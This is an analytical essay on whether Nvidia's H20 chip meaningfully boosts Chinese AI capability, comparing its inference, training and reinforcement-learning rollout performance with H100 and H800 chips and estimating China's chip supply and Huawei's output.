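| 1 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,114 | 1,771 |
| 44 | 20.8 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,114 | 2,106 |
| 100 | 47.3 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,114 | 4,786 |
| 295 | 139.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,114 | 14,118 |

At 37 users, the H20 takes as long to do its arithmetic as to read from memory, and beyond that, extra users slow everyone down without raising total output. The H100 doesn't reach that point until about 295 users. Its total output overtakes the H20's just above 44 users and is 6.7 times as high at 295, when each user would get 48 tokens a second from the H100 and 7 from the H20.

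In the simple case, the claim is true for small batches and badly wrong for large ones. Real services differ from this case in several ways, some of which help the H20 considerably.

### Long contexts and mixtures of experts

Each user has a separate KV cache, so adding users increases the amount of data the chip must read from memory as well as the arithmetic it must do. The H20 is good at reading from memory.

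*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company StepFun, calculates how much reading and arithmetic several models need for their caches. With a context of about 8,000 tokens, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B requires the chip to read 1.07 gigabytes and do 17 billion operations per token for its cache. If each user of the 70-billion-weight model needs the same, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 99 users instead of 44. With a context of 32,000 tokens, the cache is four times as large, and the H20 stays ahead at any number of users.

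Memory size also affects inference speed. After the weights are loaded, an 80-gigabyte H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for 9 of the 1.07-gigabyte caches, while a 96-gigabyte H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for 24. A single H20 would then produce about 1,000 tokens a second and a single H100 about 380, a far larger lead than 20 percent. The comparison is somewhat artificial, since an operator with H100s would spread the model over several of them and have plenty of room, but it shows that the advocates' figure can be too low as well as too high.

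Mixture-of-experts models also suit the H20. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as the R1 reasoning model, divides most of its weights into blocks called experts. In most layers, it uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, plus one that every token shares. Different users' requests use different experts, so a group of chips serving many users reads nearly all the experts from memory but computes with only nine for each token.

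*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* gives a formula for the batch size at which arithmetic speed, rather than memory speed, limits a mixture-of-experts model. It divides the equivalent batch size for a dense model by the share of experts in use. For the H20, 37 divided by 9/256 is about 1,050 tokens. For the H800, which has the H100's arithmetic and memory speeds, the result is about 8,400. These totals cover all the chips that share the experts, so a group of sixteen H20s needs 66 tokens per chip. Operators find it hard to gather enough simultaneous requests to use an H800 fully on such a model.

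### DeepSeek's attention

Another feature of DeepSeek's models has a strong effect in the opposite direction. DeepSeek compresses the KV cache, which the attention part of the model reads, using a method called multi-head latent attention. Somala puts the saving at over 90 percent, but the method requires more arithmetic for each byte the chip reads.

An H20 can do 74 operations at 8-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an H800 can do 591. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* calculates that DeepSeek's attention needs 512 operations per byte, which is close to ideal for the H800 but about seven times what the H20 can do in that time. Attention in Qwen3 235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, needs only 32. The table applies the step-time rule to the paper's figures for one user's attention at a context of about 8,000 tokens.

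| Model | Data read per token | Operations per token | Time on an H20 | Time on an H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 GB | 25 billion | 0.20 ms | 0.24 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 GB | 147 billion | 0.50 ms | 0.09 ms |

The H20 keeps its 20 percent lead on Qwen3 but is nearly six times slower on DeepSeek-V3. Changing the batch size would not help, because each user's cache requires its own computation.

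On an H20, even very long contexts do not make memory the bottleneck again with DeepSeek's method, because memory reads and arithmetic grow together as the context gets longer. Somala thought they would, and that may be true on an H100 or H800, where memory and arithmetic are more closely balanced. *GQLA* (2026), which proposes an attention design that adapts to different chips, also finds that attention tuned for the H800 reaches the arithmetic limit of the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with faster memory, and leaves part of its bandwidth idle.

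Which chip costs less per token depends on the model. StepFun estimated rental prices of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800. At those prices, and assuming the chips always run at full speed, a million tokens from Qwen3 235B cost 7.5 cents on H20s and 14.3 cents on H800s. A million tokens from DeepSeek-V3 cost 16.4 cents on H20s and 6.8 cents on H800s. StepFun was promoting its own attention design, which falls between those of the two models, but its inputs are mostly published specifications that anyone can check.

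Chinese companies rushed to buy H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models, which is slightly odd because those models suit the chip less well than most. They could no longer legally buy H800s, so the useful comparison was between the H20 and other chips they could still get.

### Reading the prompt

The H20's fast memory helps little during prefill. Processing a 4,096-token prompt with the 70-billion-weight model requires about 573 trillion operations. At full speed, that takes 1.94 seconds on an H20 and 0.29 seconds on an H100.

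With a single user, the H20 then gains 3.4 milliseconds on the H100 with every token it generates, so it catches up after about 485 tokens. If both chips reach only half their peak arithmetic speed during prefill, which is more realistic, it catches up after about 970. The H100 would therefore finish a short summary first, but the H20 would finish first if a reasoning model generated several thousand tokens of reasoning.

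Operators can avoid much of this problem by running prefill and decode on separate chips. A company that owns some H800s could process prompts on those and generate answers on H20s. StepFun proposes also splitting decode, with attention on one kind of chip and the remaining layers on another. It estimates that running Qwen3 235B with attention on H20s and the rest on H800s would cost 6.2 cents per million tokens, less than on either chip alone. An H20 is therefore worth more to a company that already has better chips.

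### What operators have measured

The fullest account of the H20 in use is *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the Alipay payment service. It describes how the company served DeepSeek-R1 on servers with eight 96-gigabyte H20s each, using separate servers to process the input (prefill) and generate the output (decode). With 4,096-token inputs, each prefill server processed 16,500 input tokens a second, and each decode server generated 5,700 output tokens a second.

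They offered three levels of service, which show what happens as the batch grows:

| Requests per chip | Maximum time per token | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 ms | 423 | 35 |
| 32 | 50 ms | 675 | 21 |
| 48 | 70 ms | 714 | 15 |

Four times as many requests produced only 69 percent more tokens. Going from 32 to 48 added almost nothing. (The settings differ slightly at 12 requests, but not enough to change the pattern.)

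Another test by Zhang and colleagues shows more directly that arithmetic had become the limit. In speculative decoding, a small helper model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks all the guesses in one step. This saves memory reads but uses extra arithmetic, some of it on wrong guesses. With one request per chip, checking more guesses raised output from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With 32 requests per chip, it cut output from 675 to 554, because the chip had no arithmetic capacity to spare. At 32 requests per chip, with two tokens to check for each request, the sixteen-chip group was handling 1,024 tokens per step, almost exactly the number at which arithmetic becomes the limit under StepFun's formula.

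For comparison, The Decoder reported figures DeepSeek released for its own service, which ran on H800s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the team that develops the open-source serving software SGLang, gives results for DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s. All figures below are per eight-chip server.

| Operator | Chip | Input tokens per second | Output tokens per second |
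|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | H20 | 16,500 | 5,700 |
| DeepSeek | H800 | 32,200 | 14,800 |
| SGLang team | H100 | 50,300 | 17,400 |

DeepSeek's input figure leaves out the 56 percent of input that it served from a cache of earlier work. The total with cached input was 73,700.

On output, the H800 server was 2.6 times as fast as the H20 server, and the H100 server was about 3 times as fast. The test conditions differed, however. DeepSeek's numbers are averages over a day of real traffic, while Ant's come from a steady benchmark, which probably favors the H20. According to LMSYS, DeepSeek's own profiling data show about twice the input speed of its live service. The SGLang team simulated the effect of speculative decoding in its output test and accepted delays of around 100 milliseconds between tokens, longer than Ant allowed. But no reasonable correction for these differences would turn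 a deficit this large into a 20 percent lead for the H20.

The measured gap in speed is still much smaller than the 6.7-fold gap in arithmetic, and smaller than the sixfold difference that StepFun's theoretical costs imply for DeepSeek-V3. Real services leave much of an H800's arithmetic capacity unused. At StepFun's rental prices and the measured speeds, a million output tokens cost about 31 cents on H20s and 30 cents on H800s. A Chinese company that could rent either chip would have paid nearly the same, but it would have needed two to three times as many H20s, and correspondingly more space and electricity.

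A newer test shows the H20 at its best. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (August 2026) describes how Ant engineers ran a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights, using an H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory to generate the output. A server handling a single request reached 271 tokens a second. The published figure for Nvidia's B300, a much more recent chip, was 383.7 tokens a second, 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed, with each chip measured in the number format it used.

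This is good evidence that memory matters far more than arithmetic when a server has only one user, as the 2023 estimate assumed. The B300 figure came from another group's test, so the exact ratio is less reliable. Using a server for only one user is an expensive way to run a model. The same kind of H20 server generated 4,670 tokens a second in a configuration meant for many users, about seventeen times as many.

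Configurations with many requests per chip hit the same limit as before. With inputs of about 4,000 tokens, quadrupling the requests per chip from 8 to 32 raised output only from 418 to 703 tokens a second. At 8 requests per chip, making the context 64 times as long cut output by only 17 percent. Prefill remained slow, taking 43.7 seconds for a million-token prompt on four servers even after the engineers had cut the time by a fifth.

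### Training, and the case of Hunyuan-Large

Arithmetic speed also limits pre-training. According to Somala, a chip typically uses about 10 percent of its peak arithmetic speed when writing tokens and 30 to 50 percent in training. Ten percent of an H100's peak is two-thirds of an H20's peak, so an H20 could just about keep up with an H100 when writing tokens. Thirty percent is twice the H20's peak, so it could not keep up in training.

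DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s in under two months. If H20s ran at the same share of their peak speed, it would take about 13,700 of them to finish in that time, or about a year with 2,048. Engineers might get a somewhat higher share from H20s, because the chip does less arithmetic and its memory can more easily supply the data for it. But a cluster with nearly seven times as many chips is harder to connect and to keep running. At StepFun's rental prices, each operation costs 2.7 times as much on an H20 as on an H800. A company with enough chips and money can train a large model on H20s, but it would prefer almost any alternative.

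Tencent may have trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s anyway. As their main evidence, Gupta and colleagues cite the documentation published with the code, in which Tencent names the H20 as the training chip.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for clues in the training script. It calls a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and turns on a way of sharing memory between chips that Nvidia reserves for data-center products. These clues rule out AMD's chips and consumer graphics cards. But the researchers acknowledge that the clues fit an A100 or an H100 just as well as an H20, so the identification depends on the documentation.

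The Institute for Progress points out that the instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, the much smaller stage in which a developer adjusts a model after pre-training. The institute treats the Berkeley analysis as confirmation that Tencent used H20s, but that analysis draws on the same files. Tencent also had better chips. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent used A100s for an image model that year, and that a team which had announced a game-generating model with Tencent used H100s.

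Tencent reportedly used 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train the model. The Institute estimates that this would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s, the number at which it puts the supercomputer limit. The time depends on how efficiently Tencent used the chips, and the Institute thinks nine months is more likely. The same number of H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would need about 38 days. A cluster of 10,000 H20s could have finished in two or three months, and Tencent could well have assembled one, since Nvidia made about a million H20s in 2024. There is good evidence that Tencent fine-tuned the model on H20s, and it is plausible but unproven that Tencent also pre-trained the model on them.

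The Institute's claim about inference holds only for generating tokens, where the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 when few people share the chip, or when contexts are long and the model uses ordinary attention. The claim is badly wrong for processing prompts. When serving DeepSeek's models to large numbers of people, which is what many Chinese buyers wanted the chip for, an H20 does roughly a third to two-fifths of the work of an H100 or H800. That is less than the advocates claimed in 2025, but it still makes the H20 several times more useful for inference than its TPP suggests.

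## Whether more inference capacity makes frontier models better

The value of an H20 to a Chinese laboratory depends on how the laboratory can use the extra tokens. It can let a model reason longer about each question, have the model write training data, set it to work on AI research, or generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning requires extra computation for every question, while the other uses have lasting results, either in a model's weights or in what researchers know, so every later user benefits from computation done once.

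### Longer reasoning

A question and a larger allowance of tokens go in, and a better answer comes out. The weights stay as they were.

When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that the model solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, with one attempt at each. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the score rose to 83 percent. When a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts, it rose to 93 percent. The first nine-point gain required 64 times as much inference, and the next ten points required about 16 times as much again.

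So the effect is real but takes a lot of compute. It is easiest to get on questions like these, where each answer is a single number and a program can count the votes, which is much harder to do with 64 legal briefs.

A chip shortage limits how many questions a country can answer this way more than it limits how good its best answer can be. If each of the 1,000 attempts takes 10,000 tokens, one server with eight H20s would generate them all in about half an hour at the speed Ant Group measured for DeepSeek's R1. An intelligence agency with one hard question could therefore manage with very few chips, but a company would need far more to give millions of users even 64 attempts per question. Longer reasoning is mostly a reason to worry about deployment, where the number of chips matters directly.

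### Synthetic training data

Developers make synthetic data by having a strong model solve many problems and filtering out the wrong solutions. They then train another model on the rest, and the improvement stays in that model's weights.

When it released R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. It fine-tuned one copy on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own reasoning model, and that copy scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME. It trained another copy with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that one scored 47 percent.

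This is good evidence that a strong model can pass its skill to a weaker one, but the feedback loop Somala describes requires the strongest model to write data that makes its successor even stronger. That can work where a program can check the answers, because filtering out the wrong ones adds information the model lacked. If the answers can't be checked, the successor is likely to learn the old model's mistakes along with its skills.

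The amount of inference was also modest. If each example ran to 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek discarded nine attempts for every one it kept, it generated 40 billion tokens. A hundred H20 servers, or 800 chips, could do that in under a day at Ant Group's speed. A larger data set would take more, but it seems unlikely to require a million chips.

A company can also take the data from another company's model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, cites a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model, Claude. The inference ran on Anthropic's chips, so a smaller supply of H20s in China would not have prevented the extraction.

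### AI agents doing AI research

Here the inputs are the agents' tokens and the chips needed to run the experiments they propose. The output is a finding, such as a better mix of training data or a faster way to train, which a developer can use in every later model. The gain could be larger than from any of the other uses, but the evidence for its size is the weakest. Somala argues that small advantages compound, but he does not measure how research speeds up as inference capacity grows.

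The computing available for experiments may well limit how fast frontier models improve. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. They could not separate these items, but such heavy spending before the final runs suggests that OpenAI is limited by computing as well as by ideas.

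Suppose a project needs 10 days of work by agents and then 10 days of experiments. Doubling the number of agents might cut the total from 20 days to 15, but no number of agents could bring it below 10. Many of the experiments involve training, which the H20 does slowly.

The capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026, based on chip sales, that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. At the 4.6-fold rate, a laboratory with half its rival's capacity has what the rival had five and a half months earlier. That lag is a modest handicap if research gains add up steadily, but a serious one if they compound. Whether they compound is the part of Somala's argument that most needs evidence.

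### A reinforcement learning step

The evidence for reinforcement learning is better. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. The model learned from rollouts, the answers it generated during training, and its weights retained the improvement.

Training of this kind repeats the same step hundreds or thousands of times. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RollArt*, describe a system that researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology built with Alibaba. In their main tests they used batches of 512 rollouts, in groups of eight attempts at the same problem. A step with those numbers goes as follows:

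1. The inference chips generate 512 rollouts using the current weights. On a math problem, a rollout is one long answer. On an agent task, it is a series of turns in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again.
2. Each rollout receives a score. Ordinary processors can do much of this work.
3. The training chips compare the attempts at each problem and adjust the weights to make the better ones more likely.
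4. The training chips send the new weights to the inference chips, and the next step begins.

If these parts run strictly in turn, the training chips sit idle during generation and the inference chips sit idle during the update. Developers can avoid most of the waiting by letting rollouts continue with slightly old weights. *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model with 32 billion weights learned about as well when its rollouts were one step out of date. But *WEAVE* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) says that old rollouts can make the finished model less accurate, and that production systems have mostly kept running the parts in turn for that reason.

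### Why rollouts can run on scattered chips

Rollouts do not depend on one another, so a server with a copy of the model can finish its share of the batch without exchanging anything with the other servers. It receives problems and new weights and sends back text, which takes up little space. The largest package that Gao and colleagues recorded being sent for scoring was 5.2 megabytes.

The update, by contrast, needs fast links between chips, because over slow links they would spend most of their time waiting. Each training chip calculates how the weights should change to fit its own part of the batch, and the chips then have to combine billions of these corrections before they can continue. When several chips share a single layer of the model, they also have to exchange results many times within one calculation.

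New weights have to cross from one group of chips to the other only once per step. Zhong and colleagues found that sending a model with 72 billion weights between data centers took less than 10 seconds over a link of 80 gigabits (10 gigabytes) a second, which was under 2 percent of the step. That time is possible only at about one byte per weight, but at two bytes the transfer would take about 14 seconds, still a small share of the step. The share is larger over a slower link. In *AREAL-HEX*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) connected their two kinds of chip at 1.5 gigabytes a second, less than a sixth of the speed of Zhong's link, and sending weights took 13.5 percent of the training time.

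The chips that generate rollouts do not have to be continuously available. In *RLBoost*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved rollouts to rented H100s that the cloud provider could take back at any moment, and kept the model updates on a fixed cluster. They trained on 51 to 97 percent more tokens in the same time and 28 to 49 percent more for the same money.

Somala quotes An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, who observed that many of China's claimed 10,000-chip clusters are really collections of disconnected chips in different places. Such a collection is nearly useless for pre-training a large model but could generate rollouts. A company could also spread its rollouts over many sites and keep each site below the supercomputer limit, which weakens part of the April 2025 case against the H20.

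### H20s for rollouts and H800s for updates

Chinese researchers have built several systems in which H20s generate rollouts and H800s update the weights. The table compares each mix of chips with H800s alone.

| Study | System | Model size (weights) | Chips in the mixture | Result against H800s alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | StreamRL | 7 billion | 32 H20s, plus H800s for updates | 1.23 to 1.31 times the output per dollar |
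| Yan and colleagues | AReaL-Hex | 1.5 to 14 billion | 24 H20s and 24 H800s in one setup | 1.31 to 1.50 times the speed for the same budget |
| Gao and colleagues | RollArt | 8 to 32 billion | 24 H20s and 96 H800s | 1.12 to 1.37 times the speed for about the same cost |
| Wu and colleagues | Weave | 3 to 32 billion | up to 216 H20s and 152 H800s | the same jobs for 72 percent of the cost |

All four found that adding H20s saved money. They all used the same price ratio, with one H800 costing as much as 2.85 H20s. Chinese companies have been unable to buy H800s legally since late 2023, so scarcity has probably raised the H800's price. Part of the H20's advantage in these tests may therefore come from the export controls.

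For export policy, the amount of work each chip adds matters more than the saving. This can be worked out from a test in which Gao and colleagues ran a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on six H20s and on two H800s, two sets of chips that cost about the same. On a set of math problems with long answers and few turns, where decode takes most of the time, the H20s finished in 49% to 79% of the time the H800s took. The H800s were faster on FrozenLake, a simple game that takes 20 to 100 turns, finishing in as little as 53% of the H20s' time. A task with many turns requires a lot of prefill because the agent has to keep reading new results and its own growing history.

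This test used three H20s for every H800, so each H20 did 42 to 68 percent as much work as an H800 on the math problems and as little as 18 percent as much on the game.

Yan and colleagues' figures for math problems are more favorable to the H20. Rollout tokens cost 2.72 times as much on H800s, so at their prices an H20 generated about 95 percent as many tokens as an H800. But they list the H800's memory bandwidth as only 2 terabytes a second, while the other three papers list 3.35, so their comparison may overstate the H20's relative performance. In the update step, training tokens cost 3.12 times as much on H20s, which means one H800 did the work of nearly nine H20s. That gap is bigger than arithmetic speed alone would produce, because large numbers of H20s trained together inefficiently. A cluster of H20s alone ran at less than half the speed of their mix of H20s and H800s.

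H20s were not the best choice even for all the rollouts. In another of Gao and colleagues' tests, 32 H800s handled the updates and various groups of chips generated rollouts for a mixture of tasks. A group of 208 H20s was the slowest, behind 72 H800s at about the same cost. The fastest was a combination of 64 H800s and 24 H20s, which sent only the math problems and some of the games to the H20s. (The paper describes an H20 cluster of just 32 chips and does not explain how the team tested 208, so that result deserves some caution.)

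The Weave tests are the most relevant to a company that cannot buy more good chips. Wu and colleagues replayed 200 real reinforcement learning jobs, spanning two weeks, on a cluster with 328 chips of each kind. With H800s alone, the jobs needed 328 chips at the busiest time. With Weave, they needed 152 H800s and 216 H20s. That freed 176 H800s, which a laboratory could use for pre-training.

This was also possible because Wu and colleagues let jobs take up to twice as long as they would have taken alone, with the limit varying by job, and interleaved them so that one used the H800s while another generated rollouts on the H20s. Without interleaving, splitting the work between H20s and H800s cost $940 an hour, compared with $710 for H800s alone and $510 for Weave. A company that bought H20s and split each job between the two chips without interleaving could therefore have been worse off than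 with H800s alone.

None of these comparisons used a frontier-size model. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and most were ordinary Qwen models, whose attention mechanism suits the H20 much better than DeepSeek's does. An H20 might therefore free up fewer H800s at a lab that trains models with DeepSeek's design.

### How much of each step is inference

Rollouts usually take most of the time in a reinforcement learning step, but the share depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found that rollouts took up to 73 percent of step time in the RLBoost tests, which used Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In the jobs behind Weave, rollouts with many turns took three to four times as long as the updates.

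Gao and colleagues found that generation took a lower share of the training step, 54 percent, when they used 32 H800s to train a model to fix real software. Updating the model took 23 percent, and starting the simulated computers on which it worked took 15 percent. Doubling the speed of generation would have shortened such a step by about 27 percent. When some of the simulated computers failed to start properly, the delay was much longer than everything else, so faster AI chips would hardly have shortened the step.

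Gao and colleagues also describe a much larger run, in which Alibaba used RollArt for a week on more than 3,000 chips to train a model with hundreds of billions of weights for its programming product Qoder. For each chip that updated the weights, five generated rollouts. The training chips still spent up to 62 percent of a step waiting for enough rollouts to arrive. This is strong evidence that a large Chinese developer can run short of inference capacity in reinforcement learning, though they do not say how many of the chips were H20s.

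Removing the waiting altogether would have cut the training time by an estimated 22 percent, and more chips would have removed only some of the waiting. In every step, the longest response was more than five times as long as the average. The model writes each response one token at a time, so adding a second server would not finish the longest one sooner.

Zhong and colleagues found a similar limit. When they added chips to generate a fixed batch of rollouts, the time fell at first but soon leveled off, because each server still had to read all the weights for every token. In the RLBoost tests, times kept improving up to double the number of chips. In either case, a laboratory that wants to make full use of a much larger supply has to generate more rollouts per step or train more models at once. That would keep the chips busy but would not necessarily produce a better model.

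### How laboratories divide their computing

If reinforcement learning is a small part of a laboratory's work, even a large improvement in rollouts matters little. DeepSeek, which has published the clearest figures, reported using about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours to turn its V3 base model into R1, roughly 5 percent of the approximately 2.8 million it used to train V3. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it reported that training after pre-training used more than 10 percent as much computing as pre-training itself. The share was rising, but pre-training still took most of the computing in those models.

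These figures leave out everything a laboratory tries before the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs, including pre-training and reinforcement learning, took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. They put the share at 12.3 percent for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, over periods from mid-2024 to late 2025. Some of the remaining spending paid for inference, which was used to generate synthetic data and to do trial runs of reinforcement learning, but outsiders do not know how much.

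In the production clusters that Wu and colleagues studied for Weave, the number of reinforcement learning jobs rose from 5,000 a month in April 2025 to more than 14,000 in September. Jobs vary in size, so the number of chips used may not have risen in proportion.

Users compete with research for the same hardware. Epoch AI has compared the two kinds of spending at three companies:

| Company | Period | Research computing | Computing for users | Users' share of the two |
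|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their IPO filings. The figures for Anthropic are less certain because Epoch AI derived them from press reports of the company's projections.

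Serving users took up very little of the two Chinese laboratories' computing budgets, so extra chips would probably have gone mainly to research. This does not necessarily apply to Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which placed the largest H20 orders and run services for hundreds of millions of people. If ByteDance bought 100,000 H20s and used 95,000 for its chatbot, its researchers would gain only 5,000.

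Spending on computing has grown since. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Neither total shows how much went to rollouts.

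### When more rollouts stop helping

Skeptics can accept all of these measurements and still doubt that more H20s would produce much better models, because faster rollouts only help if the model can learn something from them.

Whether more inference capacity improves a model depends on how capable the model is after pre-training. In the method Gao and colleagues used, each update compares eight attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if all eight fail. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. For a model that solves it one time in a thousand, the chance is below 1 percent, and even 64 attempts raise it only to about 6 percent. Partial credit for incomplete solutions reduces this problem, but a laboratory with a weak base model still needs far more inference to teach it the same thing.

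DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. After reinforcement learning, its own large base model scored 71 percent on the 2024 AIME, while the much smaller Qwen base model scored 47 percent. A country with plenty of H20s but few good training chips could be limited to applying reinforcement learning to smaller base models.

Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. OpenAI plotted o1's improvement against it on a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the amount of computing by the same factor. If every tenfold increase brings roughly the same gain, doubling the number of rollouts brings only about 30 percent of that gain. The cheap early gains that Amodei described in January 2025 therefore became harder to repeat as budgets grew. But diminishing returns also make a chip shortage more serious, because a laboratory that needs ten times as many rollouts for its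 next improvement will be held back more than one that needs twice as many.

The kind of task also matters. Developers have been moving from math problems toward agents that write software and use websites, where the H20 did worst. Gao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by processing the input on H800s and generating the output on H20s. This made rollouts 11 to 21 percent faster for a small mixture-of-experts model but only 3 to 5 percent faster for an ordinary one, and it tied up H800s that could have been used for training.

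There is a fairly strong case that a Chinese laboratory with some H800s can use H20s to do more reinforcement learning, but nobody outside the laboratories can yet say how much better this would make its best model.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a series of training runs that started from the same frontier-size base model and differed only in the number of rollouts, with each run using, for example, four times as many as the one before. If scores on unfamiliar tasks were still climbing steeply at the numbers of rollouts laboratories use today, inference capacity would deserve much of the importance that the H20's opponents give it. If scores had levelled off, a better base model and the chips to train it would matter more. The leading developers have probably run similar experiments for their own planning.

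A breakdown of chip hours into pre-training, rollouts, weight updates, experiments, synthetic data and serving users would also help. Figures like the 62 percent from Alibaba's run, collected over many runs, would show how often training chips wait for inference and how much of that waiting more chips could remove.

The simplest evidence is how buyers used the H20s they already had. If most ran chatbots, the strongest objection to selling more would be that they let China deploy its models widely. If a large share generated training rollouts while H800s updated the models, the sales were also helping to build the next models.

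## How much capacity the sales would add to China's own supply

When Nvidia received the April 2025 letter, China had about a million H20s, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered roughly 1.3 million more. The Institute for Progress estimated the number ordered by dividing reported orders of at least $16 billion by a price of about $12,000 per chip. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price between $10,000 and $13,000, so the same money could have bought 1.2 to 1.6 million chips.

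Nvidia's accounts suggest that the letter stopped about two-thirds of this. The company had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it lost about $10.5 billion in sales over the rest of that quarter and the next, or 875,000 chips at $12,000 each. The two sums together are close to the reported orders. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts the country's chips source by source, puts the number of H20s bought before the sales stopped at just under 1.5 million.

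### The same chips on two scales

Analysts usually express a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 on this scale, but as 1.2 H100s when measured by memory bandwidth.

The table compares the H20s with American capacity. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 20 million H100s. Epoch AI also estimates that AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second. The percentages are based on the assumption that the United States has three-quarters of each total, the Institute for Progress's estimate of the American share of computing power.

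| Chips | Arithmetic (H100-equivalents) | Compared with US | Memory bandwidth | Compared with US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H20s already in China | 150,000 | 1.0% | 4.0 million TB/s | 8% |
| 1.33 million H20s on order | 200,000 | 1.3% | 5.3 million TB/s | 10% |

The orders look nearly eight times as large when measured by bandwidth as when measured by arithmetic. The world totals used for comparison date from about a year after the orders, so they understate how large the orders were relative to supply at the time. Total bandwidth had been growing about fourfold a year, so in early 2025 the chips on order would have equalled roughly 40 percent of American bandwidth.

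Real workloads fall between the two scales. In the tests on DeepSeek's models, H20 servers produced about a third as much output as H100 servers when many people used them at once. At that rate, 1.33 million H20s would do the work of about 440,000 H100s, or 3 percent of the later American total. The orders were a small addition to China's capacity for pre-training and a considerably larger one to its capacity for running models.

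### Huawei's output

Huawei's best AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Estimates of how many Ascend chips the company makes differ by a factor of four for 2025 and by more for 2026.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) projects Huawei's AI chip output in two cases. The median case starts from the high end of published estimates for 2025 and assumes that output grows 2.5-fold in 2026 and doubles in 2027. The high case doubles the median case's output in every year, to test whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia even if most analysts were badly wrong. Even in the high case, Huawei would not catch up, producing about 5 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027.

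*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimated Huawei's output from the parts the company had or could get. It expected output to fall in 2026 because Huawei would run out of memory. Epoch AI used a similar method with newer information and expected output to nearly double.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | | |
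| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues forecast a similar number for 2026, but their figure for 2025 is 805,000. The case that the Council presents as extreme for 2025 therefore matches the most detailed estimate available.

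### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had also used shell companies to get about 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Each 910C needs two dies, so these were enough for about 1.45 million chips.

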